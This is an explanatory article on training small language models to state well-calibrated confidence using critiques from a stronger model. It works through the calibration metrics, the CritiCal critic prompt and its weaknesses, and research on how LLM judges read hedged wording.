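# Using a stronger language model to grade another model's confidence, and how far such grades can be trusted

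## Confidence, calibration and how they are measured

A language model that answers a question can also state how likely it is to be right, and a second, stronger model can grade that statement. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu et al., 2025) uses this yes/no question as an illustration: would a dog respond to a bell before a grey seal? Suppose a small model answers no and says it is 90% sure (50% in the original illustration). The correct answer, according to the benchmark, is yes. The stronger model is given the question, the small model's answer and stated confidence, and the benchmark's answer, and has to judge whether 90% was too high.

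The small model is the *student* and the stronger one is the *critic*. The student's *stated confidence*, here 90%, is the probability of being right that it gives in its answer, either as a number or in words such as "almost certainly". The critic's *verdict* is its judgment that this confidence is too high, too low or appropriate. The *reference answer* is the one the benchmark counts as correct. A language model also assigns a probability to every word it writes, and researchers who can see those probabilities can use them as another measure of confidence. But users of a commercial model usually see only the text, and so does a critic.

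It is tempting to call 90% obviously too much, because the answer was wrong. That doesn't follow. If a student is right nine times out of ten when it states 90%, its numbers are exactly as they should be, and the grey seal may simply be the tenth case. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, and it belongs to a set of answers, never to one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the plainest example: a model that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell in advance which answers will fail. Formally, a student is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p* that it uses,

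$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p.$$

### Three scores on ten answers

Suppose a student model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right, and it states 60% confidence on the other five and gets two right. Its average confidence is 75% but its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident. That overconfidence can be measured in more than one way.

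*Expected calibration error* (ECE) starts by sorting the answers into bins of similar confidence. Within each bin one takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins and *n*ₘ the number of answers in bin *m*. Accuracy is 0.8 in the 90% bin, a gap of 0.1, and 0.4 in the 60% bin, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, and a lower ECE indicates better calibration.

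The choice of bins affects the result. If a student is underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 90%, the two errors can cancel in one wide bin but show up separately in two narrow ones. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of methods for recalibrating classifiers, gives this sensitivity as one reason why papers testing the same method can reach contradictory conclusions.

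The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared gap between the stated confidence *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum for the ten answers is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225. Again, a lower score is better. More than a third of the total comes from the one wrong answer at 90%.

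In practice, it matters a good deal whether the student's confidence is higher when it is right. Neither score measures this directly, but *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. The student's six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the other 10 are ties. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

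Now keep the same ten answers and change only what the student states.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the first five, 60% on the other five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% on the first five, 40% on the other five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The student that states 60% every time has a perfect ECE, because six of its ten answers are right, but its confidence is useless for finding the four errors. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns against reading ECE alone for this reason. The Brier score puts this student last. It also ranks the third row above the first, because lowering 90% to 80% and 60% to 40% closes both gaps without changing the order. The Brier score therefore responds to both faults but does not show which one a student has.

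A model can have low ECE even when its stated confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, to identify dishes in photographs degraded in various ways. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all nineteen conditions. ECE was low in most of them, roughly 0.02 to 0.12, while AUROC was typically around 0.5, which is chance level. With heavily downscaled images, the model was right 92% of the time and AUROC was 0.50, though the interval around that figure runs from 0.30 to 0.70 because a hundred photographs produced only about eight errors. When the images were severely darkened, accuracy fell to 22% but stated confidence was still 87%, so ECE rose to 0.65. ECE had been low in the other conditions only where the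 photographs were easy enough for accuracy to be close to the model's nearly constant confidence.

A model can also be badly calibrated and still rank its forecasts usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that survived an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine, about 10%. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%. Its AUROC, however, was 0.714, and four of the nine successes were among the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more. Nine successes are too few to measure the quality of the ranking precisely, but a mathematician deciding where to spend computing time could still have used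 it.

The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, which will matter for training. This means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. If a student's true chance of being right is *q* and it states *p*, its expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) and is lowest when *p* = *q*. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 90% gives 0.25.

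### How well models do

Developers mostly don't publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families and found none, so the figures come from outside researchers.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison by Brier score, covering 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some require spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, some require recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and a quarter have practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. For each question, the model gives an answer and a probability from 0 to 100%. The natural baseline is random guessing with a stated confidence of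 25%, which scores 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak human baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five even though it got 69% of the questions right, far more than a guesser would, because it was too confident in its wrong answers. In a milder case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the volunteer were each right about 71% of the time but differed in calibration, with Brier scores of 0.183 and 0.105.

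*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six question sets. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were right. On true/false trivia, the format closest to the grey seal question, stated confidence was 93% for GPT-4o and 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both were right 85% of the time. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident, with a stated confidence of 83% and 86% of its answers right.

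The average doesn't show how confidence varies with difficulty, which the researchers measured with their own question set, LifeEval. Each question gives a model an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers can vary the difficulty while keeping everything else the same. The models stated an average probability of 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the actual figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where it was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes with difficulty, but too little, so people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Some of the models had probably seen the life tables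 in training, but the effect remained when the researchers dropped every response that showed signs of this.

Results for newer models vary widely. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna was slightly underconfident on specialist exam questions, with an ECE of about 0.05 to 0.06. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. The conjecture study's 0.513, for a model of the same generation, is the most extreme of these results. This variation probably comes at least as much from the questions as from the models, as the hard-easy effect would predict. Stated confidence can also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that, on a task about guessing an author's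 age, the stated confidence of five of six frontier models was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

### Why use a model as the grader

Training a student out of such habits requires feedback on individual answers, which the scores above can't usefully provide. If a bin holds only one answer, its accuracy is either 0 or 1, so the gap closes only if the student stated 0% or 100%, which is not what one wants to teach. LifeEval is a rare exception, because a life table gives the right confidence for each guess. No table gives the right confidence for an answer about dogs and seals, and the benchmark labels only the answer.

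One way to estimate the missing label is to ask the student the same question many times and count how often it is right, but this is slow. If the student succeeds 70% of the time, ten attempts give an estimate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 70% from 85%. A hundred attempts reduce the error to about 5 points, but for a training set of 2,000 questions, the size that Zong and colleagues use, that requires 200,000 answers. *ConfTuner* (2025) criticizes an earlier training method for sampling several responses per question, which takes significant computation.

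A critic needs one pass per question, so 2,000 in this case, though each pass uses a larger and more expensive model. It only has to determine whether the student's stated confidence is too high or too low, without producing the exact figure. Zong and colleagues consider this straightforward for a model that can check the student's reasoning and answer against a correct solution, but they do not test that premise. Their experiments measure how well calibrated the students are after training, not how accurate the critic's verdicts are.

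## How a critic is prompted and what it returns

Zong and colleagues use GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as the critic. The students are two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The second writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. For each benchmark, the researchers draw 2,000 training questions. The student answers each question and states its confidence, and GPT-4o critiques that confidence. The researchers then train the student on the critiques.

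On a yes/no question, the student is instructed to end with a set sentence that gives its answer and a percentage from 0 to 100 for "how sure you are about your answer", with a lower number if it isn't sure. It isn't told that it should state 50% when it has no idea whether the answer is yes or no.

### The critic's prompt

The published prompt is for StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. It opens by defining the confidence percentage the same way the student's instructions do. It then gives GPT-4o the role of a teacher who is an expert in confidence calibration. The prompt doesn't define calibration, so GPT-4o has to rely on what it learned about the term in training. It then gives a rule: "If his response is incorrect, the confidence percentage should be low."

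The prompt then gives the question, the correct answer, some facts and the student's response, including its reasoning and the closing sentence with the percentage. With the correct answer, GPT-4o can judge whether the student was right without solving the question. The facts are supporting statements that can help it find the step where the student went wrong.

The last part of the prompt gives GPT-4o its task, which is to assess whether the percentage is well calibrated. GPT-4o has to use the facts and the correct answer as a reference, and consider both "the clarity and strength of the reasoning provided" and its own knowledge of the question. It must choose between appropriate, too high and too low, and briefly explain the choice, focusing on how well the confidence fits the strength of the reasoning.

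The prompt contains nothing about the student's other answers, so GPT-4o cannot tell how often this student is right when it states 50% or 90%, and therefore cannot judge its calibration. The prompt also doesn't define a threshold for "low" or specify how close a percentage must be to the ideal one to count as appropriate.

Zong and colleagues train the student to produce each critique from the question, the student's answer and the student's confidence. They do not list the correct answer or the facts as part of that input, so the student has to learn to write the critique without the information that GPT-4o had. More conventional confidence training gives the student only the question and trains it to produce its original answer with a corrected percentage. For students that reason at length, the researchers also have GPT-4o separate its explanation from its final judgment with the special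 markers that such models place around their reasoning, apparently to keep the critiques close to how these students already write.

### Two instructions that pull apart

The rule about incorrect responses and the instruction to weigh the reasoning often support the same level of confidence, since bad reasoning tends to produce wrong answers, but they can differ. The table gives the level that each one supports.

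| Student's response | Rule about incorrect responses | Strength of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, weak reasoning | Low | Low |
| Wrong answer, strong reasoning | Low | High |
| Right answer, weak reasoning | No instruction | Low |
| Right answer, strong reasoning | No instruction | High |

In the second row, the prompt's two criteria can conflict. Suppose the student compares the hearing of dogs and seals carefully but relies on one plausible, mistaken fact about seals, answers no and states 90%. Under the rule, 90% is too high because the answer is wrong, but the strength of the reasoning may well justify it, since a careful person with the same information would also have been confident. The prompt doesn't settle which criterion matters more. "Should be low" is firmer wording than "considering", so correctness probably takes priority most of the time, but Zong and colleagues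 don't report how often GPT-4o's verdicts follow each criterion.

The rule is also one-sided, because the prompt doesn't require high confidence when the response is correct. If a student guesses right after a muddled argument and states 90%, only the reasoning counts against that figure. A critic that follows the prompt closely should find 90% too high, while one that only compares the percentage with the outcome would call it appropriate. Judging the reasoning separately from the outcome is hard in practice, since a critic that starts with the information that the answer is wrong has a reason to look for a flaw in the argument and will often find one.

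### The dog and the grey seal

In the original illustration, the student answers no with 50% confidence, but the reference answer is yes. According to GPT-4o's critique, a well-calibrated percentage would be much lower, "perhaps around 20%", because the student's conclusion was incorrect and the student had expressed uncertainty.

The second ground is weak because the student's 50% already expressed its uncertainty. On a yes/no question, 50% means that either answer seems equally likely. If GPT-4o had weighed only the reasoning, it could easily have defended a verdict of "appropriate". The 50% is too high here because of the rule that a wrong answer calls for low confidence.

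The suggested 20% is also a strange forecast. A student that gives "no" a 20% chance of being right gives "yes" an 80% chance, and should have answered "yes". The number makes sense as a way of marking the answer wrong, but not as the confidence of a student that picks the likelier of two options, which is always at least 50%. Following the advice could also worsen the student's score. If the student is right half the time on questions like this one, stating 20% instead of 50% raises its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.34.

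One of the methods that Zong and colleagues use for comparison has no critic. It assigns 20% to every wrong answer and 80% to every right one, so it would have produced the same number for the seal question. Anything the critic adds on that question must therefore be in its explanation. This is only one example, and GPT-4o's other critiques may be more discriminating.

### Variants of the procedure

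The prompt asks only for a verdict, and GPT-4o added the 20% itself. A verdict alone tells the student whether its confidence was too high or too low, but not by how much. A student that stated 90% and gets "too high" can't tell whether 85% would have been fine or whether it should have said 40%. A number gives that information, but it requires the critic to know the right confidence, which asking for a verdict was meant to avoid. Numbers are easier to check, however. A researcher can compare a suggested 20% directly with the student's success rate, the share of right answers it gives when asked the same question many times. To check a verdict, the researcher first has to decide how far the stated confidence can be from the success rate and still count as appropriate.

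**Confidence or uncertainty.** Zong and colleagues run most of their experiments twice, once with the student's stated confidence in its answer and once with its stated uncertainty about the question as a whole ("how uncertain you are about the question"). They first compared the two in five models on six benchmarks, without any training. On average, stated uncertainty had the lower ECE on open-ended questions, while stated confidence had the lower ECE and the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Their explanation is that a short list of options lets a model eliminate some and judge the remaining choice precisely, while an open question leaves a wide range of possible answers.

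The results for individual benchmarks are less consistent. StrategyQA has only two options, so confidence should do better there, and for Qwen it did, with an ECE of 0.226 against 0.283 for uncertainty. But uncertainty had the lower ECE for GPT-4o (0.079 against 0.103) and the DeepSeek student (0.247 against 0.261). On MATH-Perturb, a set of altered competition mathematics problems with open-ended answers, uncertainty had the lower ECE for all three models, as expected, but never by more than 0.022.

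Switching to uncertainty also means reversing the rule about incorrect responses, so that a wrong answer calls for high uncertainty, and it makes the scale harder to read. When the researchers construct labels for their comparison methods, they treat uncertainty as the inverse of confidence, so 100% uncertainty corresponds to 0% confidence. On a yes/no question, 100% uncertainty would then mean that the student's answer is certainly wrong. Most people would take "100% uncertain" to mean that the student has no idea, which is 50% confidence. A critic that uses the ordinary meaning will grade the same statement differently from one that uses the inverse.

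In a variant called Self-Critique, the student reviews its own response without seeing the correct answer or the facts. It is prompted to examine ambiguities, logical steps and anything it overlooked, then give a refined answer and a new confidence score. Zong and colleagues repeated this for up to five rounds with four models, including all of a model's earlier responses in each new round. Calibration improved slightly on average in mathematics but got worse on factual questions. Over the rounds, the Llama model became less confident and the Qwen model more confident, which suggests that each was amplifying a tendency it already had.

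That result can't show how much the reference answer contributes. Self-Critique removes the reference answer, but it also replaces GPT-4o with the student, which is prompted for a revised answer and percentage instead of a verdict. The experiments don't compare GPT-4o's grades of the same responses with and without the reference answer, which would isolate its contribution.

### Where the method came from, and the case for it

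Two earlier methods supplied the main ideas. The first, *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), used a stronger model to write about a student model's confidence, but took the confidence itself from repeated sampling. The student answered each of 90,000 questions 100 times. *SaySelf* grouped similar responses and set the confidence label to the share of responses in the same group as the correct one, scaled and rounded to a whole number from 1 to 10. GPT-4 then compared the groups and wrote a short explanation, in the first person, of what the student was unsure about.

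One example in their prompt concerns the husband of an actress who starred in the film *Sky High*. Only 6% of the student's responses named the right actress, while 33% named a particular wrong one, and the explanation describes the student as unsure between the two. Xu and colleagues forbade GPT-4 to mention whether any response was correct, because the student does not have the correct answer when it responds. The explanation can therefore give only reasons for doubt that might have been available to the student at the time. In the later method's seal example, by contrast, GPT-4o's critique cites the incorrect conclusion as a reason for lower confidence.

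The written explanations seem to have mattered. When the researchers left them out of the training data, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.49 on HotpotQA, the question set they trained on. Zong and colleagues still object that the student in this scheme learns to imitate a reference explanation and confidence score but gets no criticism of the confidence it had stated. They also object that the sampling is inefficient.

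The second method is critique fine-tuning. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to criticize answers instead of copying good ones. They took 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with answers of unreliable quality, and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. A model then learned to produce the critique *c* from the question *x* and the flawed or correct answer *y*, by maximizing

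$$\log P(c \mid x, y).$$

The trained model answers new questions without writing a critique first. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1% on six mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 50.4% after training on answers written by GPT-4o. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the critic, it still averaged 52.0%.

Those gains came despite faulty critiques. When Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques by hand, roughly 20% contained inaccuracies, such as a correct step marked as wrong, a missed error or an imprecise explanation. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Errors may matter more in critiques of confidence, because nobody can tell from one response whether 70% was the right confidence, whereas a person who knows the mathematics can check whether a step is valid.

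Zong and colleagues took the idea from critiquing answers and applied it to confidence. The right confidence number is hard to find, but they think it is easy to judge whether a given number is too high or too low. They add that a written critique can explain what is wrong, so the student learns more than it would from a corrected number alone.

They also argue that a critic can improve a student's calibration without being better calibrated itself. On MATH-Perturb, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.526, worse than the DeepSeek student's 0.480, yet the student's ECE fell after training on GPT-4o's critiques. GPT-4o has the reference answer when it grades but not when it states its own confidence, so it could be poor at stating confidence and still adequate at grading.

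The direction of a confidence error is easier to judge than its size when the error is large, but this is doubtful when the error is small. If a student states 95% confidence on a question it gets right 40% of the time, a critic needs only a rough idea of the success rate to see that 95% is too high. But suppose the student states 70% and the critic can place the success rate only somewhere between 55% and 85%. Then the critic can't tell whether the confidence is too high or too low. It can't justify "appropriate" either, because that verdict requires ruling out a sizeable error in both directions. To do that, it needs an estimate of the success rate nearly as precise as the one that asking only for a direction was meant to make unnecessary.

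## Whether the critic can read how confident the student is

When the student states its confidence as a percentage, as in Zong and colleagues' experiments, the critic has little to interpret. Most text that models write instead contains phrases like "probably" or "I think", or bare assertions, so the critic must work out how confident the student sounds before grading the text.

Suppose the student in the seal example had written "probably no" instead of stating 90%. The critic would have to decide what probability "probably" conveys, which for most readers is near 70%, and keep its own belief about dogs and seals out of that judgment. "Probably no" expresses the same confidence whether the correct answer is yes or no, but the critic is given the reference answer and may read the phrase as weaker when the student was wrong.

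Having the student state a percentage removes the first difficulty but only part of the second. GPT-4o also weighs the student's reasoning, and a student can write there that it isn't sure about seals before stating 90%. Zong and colleagues don't report whether such wording changes GPT-4o's verdicts when the percentage stays the same.

### Putting numbers on another speaker's words

Belem, Kelly and colleagues tested both difficulties on people and on ten language models of the time in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024). They first showed 94 people sentences expressing a named speaker's confidence in a claim, for example that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets. The sentences used 14 different confidence phrases, including "almost certain" and "unlikely". Participants estimated how probable the speaker thought the claim was, from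 0 to 100 in steps of five. They knew nothing about Maria's boss, so their numbers reflected the phrase and not their own opinion of the claim.

The models then did the same task. Each model's score was the chance that its number matched that of a randomly chosen person. The average person scored 17.6%, and always giving the most popular number for each phrase would score 27.6%. Google's Gemini scored 25.4% and GPT-4 24.4%. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person, mostly because their answers varied less. Only the two weakest, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, did not give higher numbers to stronger phrases.

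In the second part, the researchers replaced the statements about Maria's boss with 60 general-knowledge statements. They wrote these from trivia questions, using the correct answer for the true ones and a wrong answer for the false ones. The task was still to report the speaker's confidence, so the truth of the statement should have made no difference. It made little difference to people's readings, but the six models that matched people best read the same phrases as 7.0 points less confident on average when the statement was false. The gap varied widely by phrase, from 49.5 points for "possible" to only about 6 for "uncertain".

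A further test with 400 statements from school science questions gave larger gaps, from 5.9 points for OLMo 7B to 17.3 for Llama 3 70B. Only Gemma 2B showed no significant gap. Llama 3 70B had been among the best models at interpreting the neutral sentences, so being good at interpreting a phrase evidently doesn't stop a model's own opinion from affecting its answer.

This result probably carries over to a critic that grades confidence expressed in words. The models were explicitly told to report the speaker's view and still drifted towards their own, so telling a critic to grade only the student's confidence may not be enough. A critic with a reference answer also has a firmer belief about the truth than a model relying on memory. The size of the effect is uncertain because the ten models date from 2024 or earlier and they gave a number rather than a verdict.

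If a critic does drift in this way, it will tend to rate the student's confidence as appropriate even when it is too high or too low. It will read a wrong answer as less confident than other readers do, so it will return "too high" less often than it should. It will read a right answer as more confident, so it will also miss underconfidence. For "probably", a shift of 7 points would rarely change the verdict on a badly overconfident student. But a student that writes "it is possible that" could go uncorrected almost regardless of what the phrase conveys to a reader.

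### How judges score decisiveness

Researchers who study hedging already use language models for the reading step alone. They ask an LLM judge to score *decisiveness*, meaning how certain a text sounds whether or not it is true. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the decisiveness of a claim *A* in a response *R* to a question *Q* as

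$$\text{dec}(A; R, Q) = \Pr(A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q),$$

where the probability is the one that a reader would give to *A* with nothing but the response to go on. Their judge, Gemini Ultra, saw a few worked examples, extracted the claim from each response and gave it a score between 0 and 1.

They needed this score to find out whether models' hedges match the confidence that the models actually have. To estimate that confidence, they asked each model the same question 20 more times and counted how many of the new answers didn't contradict the first. The gap between the two numbers then shows whether the wording was too strong or too weak. This is close to what a critic does, except that the reading and the comparison are separate steps, and a researcher can check the reading on its own. (Without special instructions, none of the models hedged at all, even on questions where their answers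 kept changing. A critic of ordinary model text would therefore mostly be reading bare assertions.)

To check the judge, Yona and colleagues rewrote 100 answers to include a hedge such as "highly likely" and compared the judge's average score for each phrase with the probabilities people gave the same phrases in a public survey. The scores and probabilities agreed well on a chart, but the researchers gave no correlation coefficient. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the check with 300 answers and found a correlation of only 0.210 for the original setup. They tried seven judge models with several prompts, and the best combination, Gemini 2.0 Flash with a revised prompt, reached 0.665. It also reached 0.680 on 800 longer texts from various fields that people had rated for assertiveness. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same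 texts to choose the best combination.

Google has since begun to retire that model. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) repeated the validation with its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. Agreement rose to 0.884 on short answers but was no better than before on longer texts, at 0.629.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a coarser scale in an audit of AI search engines and research agents. An LLM judge, GPT-5 by default, rated how confident each answer to a debate question sounded, from 1 to 5. On 100 answers, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of two human annotators.

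| Study | Judge | Texts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | Gemini Ultra | 100 short answers | Chart only |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 300 short answers | 0.665 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 800 longer texts | 0.680 |
| Gani and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 300 short answers | 0.884 |
| Gani and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 759 longer texts | 0.629 |
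| Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 answers to debate questions | 0.72 |

These figures show that a judge can put texts in roughly the order that people would, but a critic also needs the readings themselves to be accurate. If a judge read every text as 20 points more confident than people do, the correlation would be perfect, yet a critic using those readings would return "too high" far too often. Gani and colleagues also report mean squared errors, which are more informative here. They correspond to a typical error of about 14 points on short answers and 19 on longer texts. An error of 14 points is about what you would get from estimating the student's success rate from ten attempts. A critic that reads confidence expressed in words has this error in addition to its uncertainty about what the student's confidence should have been.

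The figure of 0.884 also deserves some caution. The 300 short answers repeat a small set of survey phrases in different sentences, so the test covers far fewer expressions than its sample size suggests. The judge's prompt also includes some of the target scores. Its worked examples give 0.689 for "probably" and 0.506 for "about even". These match the values Gani and colleagues list for those phrases elsewhere in the paper, and apparently come from the same survey.

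One example in the prompt has the wrong score under Yona and colleagues' definition of decisiveness. It states that there is little chance that anyone other than a certain Peruvian novelist directed *Mata*, from which a reader would conclude that he almost certainly did. But the example's score is 0.129, the value of "little chance" by itself. A judge that learns from this example will score the hedge and ignore how the rest of the sentence changes its meaning.

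Another example, a sentence about evolutionary biology, contains the word "likely" and has a score of 0.267, while the paper's list gives "likely" 0.71. The lower score seems to come from the data on longer texts, where people rated how assertive a passage was. A critic of calibration needs to know how probable the writer thinks the claim is, and a cautious academic sentence can convey a probability of 70% without sounding assertive. Refusals cause a similar problem, because the same prompt has the judge give the maximum score to a response that avoids the question.

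In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) instead told their human raters to give refusals a 0. They also built a more varied test. Four models wrote hedged answers to factual questions at five levels of confidence, and crowd workers rated from 0 to 100 how confident each answer sounded. On these 1,622 expressions, GPT-5 with a prompt in the style of Yona and colleagues had a mean squared error of 278, a typical error of nearly 17 points. A simpler, direct prompt reduced this to 183, or between 13 and 14 points. A small model they trained on human ratings achieved 51, or about 7 points, at almost no cost.

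The comparison favours the small model somewhat, because it learned from the same pool of raters that supplied the test. Of the 50,000 ratings that passed the first checks, the researchers kept only 12,762, after removing those more than one standard deviation from the average for their confidence level. People therefore disagree about hedges much more than the final averages suggest, and part of any judge's error reflects the lack of a single correct reading. Still, the result suggests that even a general-purpose model as strong as GPT-5 doesn't necessarily read hedges well, and that a critic of verbal confidence might work better if a specialised tool first converted the words to a number.

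Even if the critic judged perfectly how confident a phrase sounds to people, it might still misjudge how confident the student was. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated the confidence of 13 models on 11 datasets by repeated sampling, then computed each model's average confidence when it used a particular hedge. Their extraction model identified hedges reliably, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.0 on 300 samples checked by hand, but the confidence associated with a hedge was less stable across datasets. For GPT-5, a hedge's average on one dataset predicted the model's confidence on new questions from the same dataset with an average error of 0.11, but the error rose to 0.26 on questions from other datasets.

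A critic that always reads "probably" as 70% will often misjudge how often the student would give the same answer if sampled repeatedly. That isn't necessarily a fault if the aim is to keep readers from being misled, because the probability the word conveys to them is then what matters. A student that uses "probably" for answers it would give only 40% of the time should, for that purpose, get the verdict "too high". But the critic's explanation may be misleading if it tells the student that it was too sure of itself, when the problem was its choice of words.

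None of these researchers asked the judge whether the confidence was justified. Venkit and colleagues wanted to flag overconfidence but found it difficult to determine how much confidence was acceptable for a given question, so they counted an answer as overconfident only if it had the top confidence rating and presented just one side of the debate. The correlations for short factual answers pool true and false statements, so they don't show whether the newer judges still have the bias that Belem and colleagues found.

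### Whether the wording sways the grade

A critic may read the student's confidence correctly and still let it influence other parts of the grade. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured this with a benchmark called EMBER. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing chatbot, and had GPT-4o add either a hedge ("I'm not sure, but") or an expression of certainty ("I am confident that") to each one. Human annotators checked the results and corrected unnatural wording. Five LLM judges then saw the question, the reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Their decisions should have been the same whichever words were added, because the added words don't affect correctness.

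The table gives the share of correct decisions, in percent, on the answers by GPT-4.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 88.6 |

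Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right answers once they contained a hedge. Its accuracy on wrong answers rose by 40 points, but only because it called most hedged answers wrong. GPT-4o, Zong and colleagues' critic, showed a milder version of the same pattern, with its accuracy on New Bing's right answers falling from 88.9% to 82.3%. Expressions of certainty made much less difference and mostly lowered the scores slightly, so the judges in this test penalised doubt without rewarding confidence.

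The table only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that larger judges are more robust. GPT-4o lost 19 points on right answers while Llama-3-70B lost 3, and GPT-4-turbo became slightly more lenient towards hedged answers. Part of the drop may come from hedges such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could mistake for a refusal. Human judges didn't seem to have that problem. On a sample of 100 questions, they were right 87.3% of the time with plain answers and 87.0% with hedged ones.

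This finding applies fairly directly to a critic that has to decide for itself whether the student was right, because EMBER's judges did the same, with the reference answer in view. (Judges can disregard a reference answer for other reasons too.) A student that hedges a right answer may be underconfident, in which case the critic should grade its confidence "too low". A critic that mistakes the answer for a wrong one will likely grade the hedge as appropriate, or even ask for more doubt. The risk is greatest with free-form answers. On a yes/no question, the critic only has to compare one word with another, and a researcher can also check correctness with a simple program and give the critic the result.

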